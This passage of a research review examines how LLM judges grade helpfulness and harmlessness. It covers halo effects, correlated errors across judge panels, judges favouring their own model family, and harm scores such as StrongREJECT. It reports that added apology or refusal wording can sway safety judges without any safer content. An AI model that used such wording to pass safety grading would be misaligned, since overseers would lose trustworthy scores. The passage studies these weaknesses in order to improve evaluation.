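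The reward model and the cost model can also share errors because of their annotators and data. In Safe RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings cover the same pairs of responses, and annotators gave both rankings in one sitting. Annotators agreed more when the two questions were separate, which suggests that they understood the task better, but they could still share a bias. If most of them rated confident answers as both more helpful and less harmful, the two models would learn the same error. DeepSeek reduced this risk by using different prompts and different kinds of label for each model. However, its helpfulness labels came from another DeepSeek model, so any bias in that model's judgements would carry over into the reward.

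A developer can't determine from the two scores alone how much error remains. Afrin and Shihab prove the equivalent result for several judges of one quality: adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. A developer therefore needs some outside evidence about the responses.

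## Can an LLM judge tell helpfulness from harmlessness?

An LLM judge can rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which a single reward score doesn't allow. But separate ratings are useful only if they measure different things. Psychologists call this discriminant validity, meaning that scores meant for different constructs should behave differently. The main threat to it is the halo effect, in which a rater's impression on one criterion, or overall, influences its ratings on the others.

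Researchers have found plenty of evidence of halo effects in LLM judges, mostly on criteria such as fluency, coherence and style. There is less evidence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and much of it comes from experiments that graded only one of the two.

### Criteria that collapse into one

The problem first became clear in 2024, in studies of judges that rated news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that most of the correlations between GPT-3.5's scores on the four criteria were well above those between human experts' scores. The model's scores for one criterion sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different criterion better than their scores for the same one. They then damaged texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a single criterion (putting verbs in the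 wrong form, for example), to check whether scores on unrelated criteria stayed the same, and found that even GPT-4 confused the criteria.

Part of the effect comes from the order in which the judge scores the criteria. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 wrote all four scores in one output, and a high score on one criterion tended to lead to a high score on the next. Moving coherence from first to last slightly lowered its correlation with the experts' ratings, from 0.400 to 0.368. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a broader version of the problem, in which the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt, even though the response is the same.

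Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested criteria that included safety. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from real users. Four judges compared each model's responses with a baseline model's. In a single output, each judge gave verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each should count, and then chose an overall winner. The prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria. Correctness and completeness come close to helpfulness, which is not named among the five.

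For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation averaged across the judges was above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges had reduced five criteria to nearly a single criterion.

The correlations alone don't establish that, though it may well be right. The models under test ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. A model that weak will lose on correctness, completeness and style, so even a judge with no halo effect would produce high correlations. The prompt also linked two criteria by telling the judge that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. The 0.93 figure is also weak evidence about safety in particular, because six of the ten pairs of criteria don't include it.

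The study's other main test was whether the five verdicts account for the overall one. If f₁ to f₅ are a judge's scores on the criteria and o is its overall score, the simplest model is

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε,

where the β's are the weights the judge seems to use and ε is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. The researchers also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, in case a judge combined them in a more complicated way. It helped very little.

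| Judge | Variance in overall verdicts left unexplained | Verdicts that software could not extract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 51.9–60.6% | 0.6–5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 70.8–90.5% | 7.9–16.7% |

The ranges cover different settings, and both reasoning models did better when they reasoned before answering. The last column matters because an unreadable verdict counted as a tie. This scoring must have added noise to DeepSeek's results, though it can't explain the 26% for GPT-4o-mini.

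Other judges have been much more consistent with their own criteria. Bhat and Varma's *What makes the whole?* tested four models on summaries, dialogues and essays, and found that scores on individual traits explained 75.5% to 93.4% of the variance in overall scores. The layout of the rubric mattered far more than the choice of model, which may be why the two studies differ. But this consistency doesn't prove good judgement. The judges' ranking of which traits mattered most had almost no relation to the human ranking, and a judge whose overall scores could be closely predicted from its trait scores didn't necessarily react when the researchers made one trait worse.

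Safety was the weakest criterion in Feuer and colleagues' study. Some judges scored it less consistently from question to question than they scored correctness, completeness or style, and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave no usable safety verdict in 33% of cases, compared with 0.1% for correctness. It often wrote "N/A", which counted as a failure but is a reasonable answer when two responses to a coding question raise no safety issue. The result is partly due to the benchmark, which gives judges few chances to show they can recognise harm.

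Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so they argue that the collapse doesn't come from asking judges to score all the criteria at once. They didn't run this test on safety. A stable ranking is weak evidence about halo effects when some of the models are so much better than others.

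### How to separate halo from a true correlation

A raw correlation between two grades reflects both the halo effect and any real relation between the qualities. For helpfulness and harmlessness, even the sign of that real relation depends on the requests. A wrong answer about the safe dose of a painkiller is both harmful and unhelpful, so the two qualities are positively correlated on requests like that. They are negatively correlated on requests for bomb-making instructions, where a refusal is harmless but unhelpful.

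A low correlation can therefore be as misleading as a high one. A halo effect can hide a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, as the judge's preference for polished prose did in the earlier example, and an evaluator could easily take two uncorrelated grades as proof that the judge assesses the two qualities separately.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a method that tries to remove the real relation first. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five skills, three times each. A statistical model called many-facet Rasch measurement then predicted every score from three things: the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the skill. The residual is the part of the score that this prediction misses:

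residual = (actual score − predicted score) / standard deviation of the score.

Suppose the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument, and a judge gives 160 for each, so both residuals are positive. If this judge's residuals on different skills consistently rise and fall together across essays, some overall impression is probably affecting them all. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals over the ten pairs of skills.

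Raw correlations between the skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. After the adjustment, residual halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across individual judges. Much of the raw correlation therefore arose because people who write well tend to be good at several skills, but a clear halo remained.

Human raters also show a halo effect. In Sunkavalli's pre-registered comparison, the LLM judges' halo was at or above the human range, but the judges scored Portuguese essays while the people scored English ones. In a later check, the judges and two trained raters scored the same traits of the same English essays, and the result reversed.

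| Essay set | Residual halo of judges: range (median) | Residual halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On each set, one of the two human raters had at least as much halo as every LLM judge. This is the best evidence that LLM judges are no worse than trained humans in this respect, but it's fragile. When the statistical model included only the human raters, their residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.26. Adding the judges raised it to between 0.36 and 0.59, although the humans' scores hadn't changed.

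A likely reason is that the judges far outnumbered the humans, so the model's estimate of an essay's quality moved towards the judges' consensus. Someone who disagreed with that consensus about an essay as a whole would then appear to have more halo, even if they were right. Sunkavalli ran the check only after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) returned to the four criteria from the 2024 studies. Experts' scores for coherence and relevance agreed fairly well with each other, as did their scores for consistency and fluency, but agreement between the two pairs was slightly negative. Crowdworkers gave each summary nearly the same score on all four criteria. Two LLM judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did but grouped them differently, so a judge can distinguish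 between criteria and still be wrong about how they relate.

These results may not carry over to safety. An essay can have both good grammar and a good argument, but a judge of chatbot responses has to recognize that a response can be very helpful because it is dangerous. LLMs are also trained with rewards for certain ways of refusing, which may link helpfulness and harmlessness in a way that nothing links grammar and argument.

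### Six judges on violence and regulated advice

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, whose six-question prompt came up earlier, asked judges about both safety and helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses. The English responses included 56 to requests about violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects, and 300 to requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score or assessing a job candidate.

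The researchers measured how well the six judges agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The percentages in brackets are plain agreement.

| Question | Violence and similar | Regulated advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |
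| Is it helpful? | 0.78 (90%) | 0.19 (90%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (99.8%) |
| Does it carry warnings? | 0.52 (81%) | 0.13 (82%) |

Judges agreed on helpfulness about 90% of the time in both columns, but alpha fell from 0.78 to 0.19. Nearly all the advice counted as helpful, so judges answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 88% of the time. They agreed on whether the advice was safe slightly less often than expected by chance.

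The high figures for violence are less impressive than they look because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests or gave a standard disclaimer. A judge that recognised the refusal could answer the questions about safety and helpfulness with little further analysis. Agreement was indeed highest on refusal. This set probably contained few of the harder cases, in which a response refuses politely but leaks something dangerous, or answers fully and safely.

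The researchers also read some of the explanations that one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave for its verdicts on advice in English and Hindi. In several cases, the judge mentioned a safety violation under helpfulness or warnings but still marked the response as safe. In another case, it marked a Hindi response unsafe for lacking a warning but marked the English original safe, even though the original lacked the same warning.

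Judges can agree and still be wrong, since different models can make the same error. When judges disagree, the study can't show which one is wrong because it had no human reference labels. The researchers also didn't measure how strongly each judge's safety verdicts were related to its helpfulness verdicts.

### Surface features that could move both grades

If the halo effect spreads an impression from one grade to another, it matters what creates the impression. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's *Safer or Luckier?* tested how five superficial features affect 11 judges from five model families. It used 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. For each pair, three trained annotators had marked which response was safer.

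In the first test, a judge compared a response with an edited copy. The edits didn't make the content safer, so the right answer was always a tie. When the edit added an apology at the start, GPT-4 Turbo favored the edited copy by 97 percentage points, GPT-4o by 83 and Llama 3 70B by 66. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while Command R favored the original by 49 points.

The second test was closer to normal use. Judges compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added the feature to all of one model's responses. The apology now moved that model's win rate by at most 15 points, which is far below 97 but still enough to reverse many comparisons. An apology strongly influences a judge when nothing else separates the responses, but it matters less when their content differs.

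In the paper's example, the added "apology" also says that the chatbot can't respond, and a list of false claims about chemtrails follows. So the experiment can't separate the effect of apologising from the effect of refusal wording. It does show that many judges give credit for a refusal that didn't happen.

Swapping the order of the two responses had an even larger effect, up to 29 points. Evaluators can average that out by running each comparison in both orders, but they have no similarly easy way to correct for the effect of an apology. The judges agreed with the human annotators between 62% and 71% of the time, and those that agreed more often were not reliably harder to fool.

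None of this work measured helpfulness grades. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) provides the closest evidence, which is on overall preference. Pasch took 49,938 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. A regression estimated how each feature of a response affected its chance of winning. The table compares these estimates with the second test in *Safer or Luckier?*.

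| Feature | Change in safety win rate, 11 judges | Change in overall win rate, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Apology with refusal wording, then a full answer | −8 to +15 points | Not tested |
| Invented source | −8 to 0 | Not tested |
| Friendly closing offer of help | −1 to +2 | Not tested |
| Greater length | −2 to 0 | +6 and +14 |
| Ethical caveat before an answer | Not tested | −5 and −11 |

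Length seems to affect preference judgments but hardly affect safety judgments. The figures of +6 and +14 are for each standard deviation of extra length. The two tests differ, however, because *Safer or Luckier?* lengthened responses without changing their meaning, whereas longer responses on Chatbot Arena often contain more information, so part of the preference for them is deserved. If the pattern holds, length bias would inflate helpfulness grades but not harmlessness grades.

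Caveats are a better candidate for a shared error. They lowered the overall win rate with both judges, and Gemini's verdict on the Hindi translation suggests that a missing warning can lower a safety grade. A caveat could therefore raise the harmlessness score and lower the helpfulness score, which would exaggerate the trade-off between them. Some of the trade-off would be real, though, because a warning about drug interactions makes medical advice safer and a needless warning wastes the reader's time.

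Even the direction of an apology's effect on the helpfulness grade is uncertain. A judge that takes the refusal wording literally would lower the grade of a response that in fact answers the question, while a judge with a strong halo effect might raise it because the response seems responsible.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether safety and helpfulness verdicts change when the same response is reworded. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each piece of regulated advice in ten ways, such as more formally, more briefly or with the conclusion first, while keeping the facts and the basic assessment. Gemini gave two versions of the same response the same safety verdict only 78% of the time and the same helpfulness verdict 76% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the figures were 99% and 97%.

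Wording can therefore change both grades, at least with some judges. A shared error would require the same rewrites to change both, and it's unclear whether they did. Some rewrites also made the recommendation more confident or more cautious, and a judge could reasonably consider overconfident financial advice less safe.

### How judges and users rate refusals

Refusals are a natural place to look for a halo effect because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict there most often. Pasch used a classifier with 88% accuracy to separate ethical refusals, in which a chatbot declines because a request may be harmful, from technical refusals, in which it lacks some ability or information.

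| How often the refusal won | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal, all comparisons | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal, ties excluded | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal, all comparisons | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical refusal, ties excluded | 26% | 31% | 27% |

GPT-4o rates ethical refusals nearly four times as favourably as users do, but part of that gap comes from ties, which users declared much more often than the judges did for every kind of response. Excluding ties almost removes the difference for technical refusals but leaves a large one for ethical refusals. The judges therefore seem to favour refusals that give an ethical reason, not refusals in general.

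The regression, which controls for length and how closely a response matches the prompt, gives a similar result for GPT-4o. An ethical refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 32 points with users and 12 with GPT-4o, while a technical refusal lowered it by about 20 points with both. The drops with Llama were larger than with GPT-4o, at 23 points for ethical refusals and 29 for technical ones. Both models penalised technical refusals more than ethical ones, whereas users penalised ethical refusals more.

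Whether this is an error depends on what the verdict is supposed to measure. Pasch makes no claim about who is right. A user who wanted help with something harmful has good reason to vote against a refusal, so the vote is a poor measure of harmlessness, and a judge giving an overall verdict may reasonably give some credit for safety. A developer who treated the same verdict as a measure of helpfulness would be counting safety twice. Pasch asked for only one verdict per pair, so the data can't show whether the judges would have left safety out of a separate helpfulness grade.

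Votes are also only one sign of what users think. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) examines whether users keep chatting after a refusal. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical requests, which provides a natural experiment. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and conversation log with enough data, users were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect.

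This result is more mixed than the votes. Users in the six other cases weren't necessarily satisfied, since someone may send another message only to repeat the request. Kireyev suspects this happened with one GPT-3.5 model, whose refusals seemed, if anything, to prolong conversations.

How a chatbot refuses matters to people too. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised users' average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. A judge may therefore be right to grade a well-explained refusal as more helpful than a blunt one, so an evaluator shouldn't count every effect of refusal wording as bias.

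### Direct evidence on the two grades

Some direct checks of LLM judges' helpfulness and safety grades look reassuring. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations that include images, an LLM judge scored GPT-4.1's responses for helpfulness in safe situations and for awareness of danger in unsafe ones. In two types of conversation, the judge's average helpfulness scores were 3.55 and 3.95, and people's were 3.58 and 3.92. For safety awareness, the judge averaged 2.77 and 3.01, and people averaged 2.81 and 3.00.

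But no response in that check received both grades. A judge could do well on it with a single idea of a "good response", one that is useful when the request is safe and careful when it is dangerous. Averages can also match because errors on individual responses cancel out. OpenAI's reviewers, mentioned at the start, rated the same responses on both qualities, but we can't tell from their agreement with the automatic graders how much one grade influenced the other.

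For harmlessness, experiments have shown that wording alone can change many judges' verdicts, and that judges disagree badly about regulated advice. The direct evidence for helpfulness is weaker. One judge's verdicts often changed when the wording did, and judges favored ethical refusals more than users did, but in overall preferences, which are only a stand-in for helpfulness. The idea that a judge's view of safety affects its helpfulness grade, or the reverse, rests mainly on halo between other criteria, in essays and summaries. It's a reasonable inference, since the same models do the grading and often write both verdicts in one output. The size of the effect is unknown, and the 0.26 from the essay audit is no guide to it, because halo varied so much between judges and sets of essays.

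Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved residual halo in Sunkavalli's essays, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses it as the main method for that reason. But separate calls can't remove a bias that affects the judge's grades on both criteria. If refusal wording sways a judge on both safety and helpfulness, the two grades will share that error even though neither influenced the other.

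## Does adding more judges remove the shared error?

A natural remedy for the biases that separate calls can't remove is to use several judges and take their average grade or majority vote.

The argument for adding judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. He showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, if each voter is right more often than not and the voters make their mistakes independently. Nine independent judges, each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, would have a correct majority 90% of the time.

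Average grades work similarly. Suppose n judges make errors with the same variance, σ², and any two judges' errors correlate at ρ. The error in their average then has variance

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. With correlated errors, the panel is only as good as a smaller number of independent judges, known as the effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

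Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.44 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99, independent judges. A thousand would be equivalent to only 2.27, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. The formula also leaves out any constant amount by which all the judges score too high, which averaging can't remove.

### What nine judges are worth

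The figure of 0.44 comes from a real panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLMs from seven companies on four tasks, with 1,000 questions each. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the likelier explanation of what happened between two events, and in RewardBench, it chooses the better of two chatbot responses. For the first three tasks, the paper counted the most common of 100 human answers to each question as correct.

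| Task | Average correlation of errors | Effective judges | Panel correct | Best single judge correct | Independent judges (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three tasks, and on MNLI the panel's lead was too small to distinguish from noise. However, Kohli needed the correct answers to find the best judge, and an evaluator without them wouldn't know which judge to pick.

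All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI questions, and their unanimous verdict was wrong on 9.1% of those. If the judges had made errors independently, it would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Kohli tried several remedies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made things worse, raising the correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number on MNLI to 1.93.

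Some of the correlation must come from ambiguous questions, which any group would tend to get wrong together. To see how much, Kohli drew ten human answers per question at random, as if from ten independent people. The ten answers were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. Ambiguity therefore probably doesn't explain most of the judges' correlation on these tasks.

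A larger panel of newer models did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave the first three tasks to 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and found them worth 1.97 to 2.23. On a test closer to safety, deciding whether public comments were toxic, a different set of 32 was worth 1.68. The count depends on the goal, and for reproducing the full spread of human answers on the first three tasks, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn people.

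Choosing judges that made different mistakes helped more than adding judges. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones whose mistakes differed, which raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and tested these panels on the same questions, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

Asking one judge repeatedly is usually a poor substitute for a panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that errors in repeated verdicts from the same model correlated at 0.66 to 0.97 on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. For the smallest model, taking five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

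### Why an earlier panel did better

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues made a good case for mixed panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They compared a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, which cost at least seven times as much to run. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with people was 0.763 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while GPT-4's was 0.627.

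Verga and colleagues' panel narrowly beat its own best member on two of the three sets of single-step questions and at ranking chatbots. On the question set above, the best member scored 0.749. Kohli therefore isn't quite right to reconcile the two findings by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge.

Both results can hold because even two effective judges are better than one, provided the panel's members are about equally good. The three small models scored similarly on that question set, from 0.726 to 0.749. But on SNLI, one of Kohli's judges was far better than the panel, so weaker judges must often have outvoted it. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline for the small models, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725.

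A mixed panel can also cancel biases that its members don't share. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy scores each judge gave various models with the scores people gave them. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

A group of models still rarely beats its best member. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, had groups of three models answer questions by majority vote. On three benchmarks, the vote beat the group's strongest member in 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of groups.

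### Different models, same mistakes

Models also make correlated errors when they answer questions rather than judge answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard with 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

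A judge that relies on its own answers will mark some wrong answers as correct. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and everything else wrong. Both are wrong on the 20 questions the judge misses. If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of them, the judge will score the model at 72% instead of its true accuracy of 60%.

Now suppose a stronger model correctly answers all 80 questions the judge gets right, plus ten more. The judge marks those ten wrong but accepts six of the model's ten wrong answers, so it reports 86% instead of 90%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 30 points to 14. The real judges likewise scored stronger models too low and weaker ones too high, especially those from their own company or family.

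Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour any model that resembles them. Their similarity measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

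Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The scores they gave correlated with the similarity between judge and model at 0.84 on average. Controlling for the models' real accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

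Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The newer panel of 32 judges fits that trend. Its effective numbers imply correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's older panel on the same three tasks. But the newer panel has up to five models from one company, which could explain some of the difference.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

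A judge may rate its own answers highly because it is biased or because they are good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two by having three trained people rate every response. Leaving out terms for the judge and the criterion, their model is

judge's score = β × human score + γ (if the response is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a relative).

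γ is the bonus a judge gives its own responses when people rate them no higher than others, and λ is the bonus for other models in its family. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers on six criteria, including helpfulness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured their relatives. The effects were small, around 0.02 where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, but that is enough to reverse the order of two strong models.

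More recent work suggests that some reported self-preference isn't bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that judges make more mistakes on hard questions, whoever wrote the answer. It tests whether a judge favors its own wrong answer more than it would favor one from a similarly capable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after controlling for quality, although individual judges varied widely.

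Family bias can affect safety scores too. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for child safety, judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, even after adjustment for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. If a single judge also grades capability, models in its family could gain on both scores. A mixed panel dilutes this bias because each judge favours a different family, but it can't remove mistakes that all the families make.

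### Does a different kind of scorer help?

LLM judges might make the same errors because they all work in much the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this by comparing three LLM judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which assign a probability to each permitted answer without writing any text. The comparison covered 5,003 judgements of essays, chatbot responses and other texts that people had already rated.

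The LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict on 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors and 86.5% of the Decider's. If the errors were independent, the rates would have been about 50% and 48%.

Combining the two kinds of scorer therefore improved accuracy only slightly. When a decision model scored the cases where its confidence was high and an LLM scored the rest, accuracy was at most 2.7 points above that of the best single judge, even with the most favourable cutoff for each test. That figure is for the cheaper LLM judges, but more expensive ones didn't solve the problem either. Decision models may still be worth using because the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much.

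This evidence doesn't rule out that scorers with greater independence would help. The Decider is a retrained LLM, and an OpenAI model labelled some of its training data, so its mistakes may have the same origin as the LLM judges' mistakes. In the tests with several human raters, the raters also disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors, so some of those "errors" may be reasonable readings.

Safety scorers can disagree far more. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven, including trained classifiers and prompted LLMs, and found pairwise kappas from 0.03 to 0.67. Low agreement doesn't prove that their errors are independent, because the scorers may define harm differently, as those from ForbiddenQuestions and JailbreakBench did. Two judges with different definitions could still both give credit for an apology.

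### One judge for safety and another for capability

Using one judge for safety and another for capability separates the errors only as far as the judges differ. In the worked example with polished prose, a single judge's generosity towards polish added ab·Var(m) to the covariance of the two scores. If two judges' generosity varies equally but correlates at r, the covariance becomes

Cov(S,C) = Cov(s,c) + ab·r·Var(m).

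The table uses the numbers from that example, where the true correlation is −0.30. In every row except the last, r is 0.44 for any two judges.

| Who grades | Covariance added by shared error | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for both scores | 0.50 | +0.11 |
| The same nine judges for both scores | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| One judge for safety, another for capability | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Nine judges for safety, nine others for capability | 0.22 | −0.06 |
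| One judge for each score, with independent errors | 0 | −0.17 |

Using one judge for safety and another for capability removes slightly more of the false covariance than having nine judges grade both, and it requires two grades per response instead of 18. Adding more judges to each side does not change the 0.22, and the real conflict between safety and capability still almost disappears.

The value of 0.44 is illustrative, because Kohli measured it on whole verdicts about the same question. A safety judge and a capability judge could share more or less error than that. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ, since the three pairs with the most similar errors on MNLI each combined judges from different companies. If both judges overrate the same polished responses by the same amount, r is 1 and the observed correlation is +0.11 again, even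 with two models.

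## When does a safety score mostly measure capability?

Safety and capability scores can be correlated even when judges make no mistakes, because some safety scores include capability by design. An accurate, detailed answer to a harmful request does more damage than a nonsensical one, so a sensible measure of harm has to account for the answer's quality.

### Harm scores that include competence

Researchers test a chatbot's safety training with jailbreaks, which reword or disguise a forbidden request so that the chatbot won't refuse it. Many early tests counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the chatbot didn't refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that an attacker wants useful information, and an incoherent answer is as useless as a refusal. Their evaluator, StrongREJECT, is an LLM judge that decides whether the response is a refusal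 (1 if it is, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0. Any other answer is rated for how specific and how convincing it is, and its score is the average of the two ratings after rescaling. An answer rated 4 for specific (0.75 after rescaling) and 3 for convincing (0.5) scores 0.625. The score therefore combines the model's willingness to help, measured by whether it refuses, with its ability to help, measured by the two ratings.

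Five people rated 1,361 responses, and StrongREJECT's scores were on average only 0.012 higher than theirs, whereas a simple search for refusal phrases scored responses 0.484 too high. Most of the other evaluators tested also overestimated harm, mainly because they gave high scores to models that didn't refuse but couldn't answer well.

StrongREJECT is still biased toward higher scores in one respect. Its prompt, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), contains an instruction for the judge to choose the higher rating when it can't decide between two. Refusals score 0 whatever the ratings, so this instruction can inflate scores only for models that answer.

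Multiplying willingness by ability means that a model can score as safe because it is incompetent. Here are three hypothetical models, where a lower score is safer:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Average quality of its answers | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and cautious | 80% | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Weak and compliant | 20% | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| The weak model after an upgrade | 20% | 0.8 | 0.64 |

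The weak model gets the best score, which correctly measures what an attacker can obtain from it today. But crediting its safety training would be a mistake, because the harm score quadruples when its developer makes it more capable without changing how often it refuses.

LLM judges often have trouble with the quality half of such a score. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful to the person who made it. For each harmful prompt, they collected five responses that met this definition and eight that didn't, some safe, some irrelevant and some useless. They then tested how reliably nearly 20 existing scorers ranked the harmful responses above the others, and the best got 0.823 out of 1.

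The LLM judges had trouble with irrelevant and useless responses, but not with plain refusals. They overrated the harm of useless affirmations, in which a model agrees to help but provides nothing of value, even when they were instructed to treat these as harmless. Two much simpler measures, ROUGE and METEOR, did better by comparing the wording of each response with a reference text. But they had the advantage of a high-quality harmful answer as the reference, which an evaluator would first have to obtain for any new prompt.

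Such an error hides part of the link between capability and harm. If a judge rated the weak model's answers 0.6 instead of 0.2, the model's score would be 0.48, and the upgrade would seem to raise harm by a third when harm had actually quadrupled.

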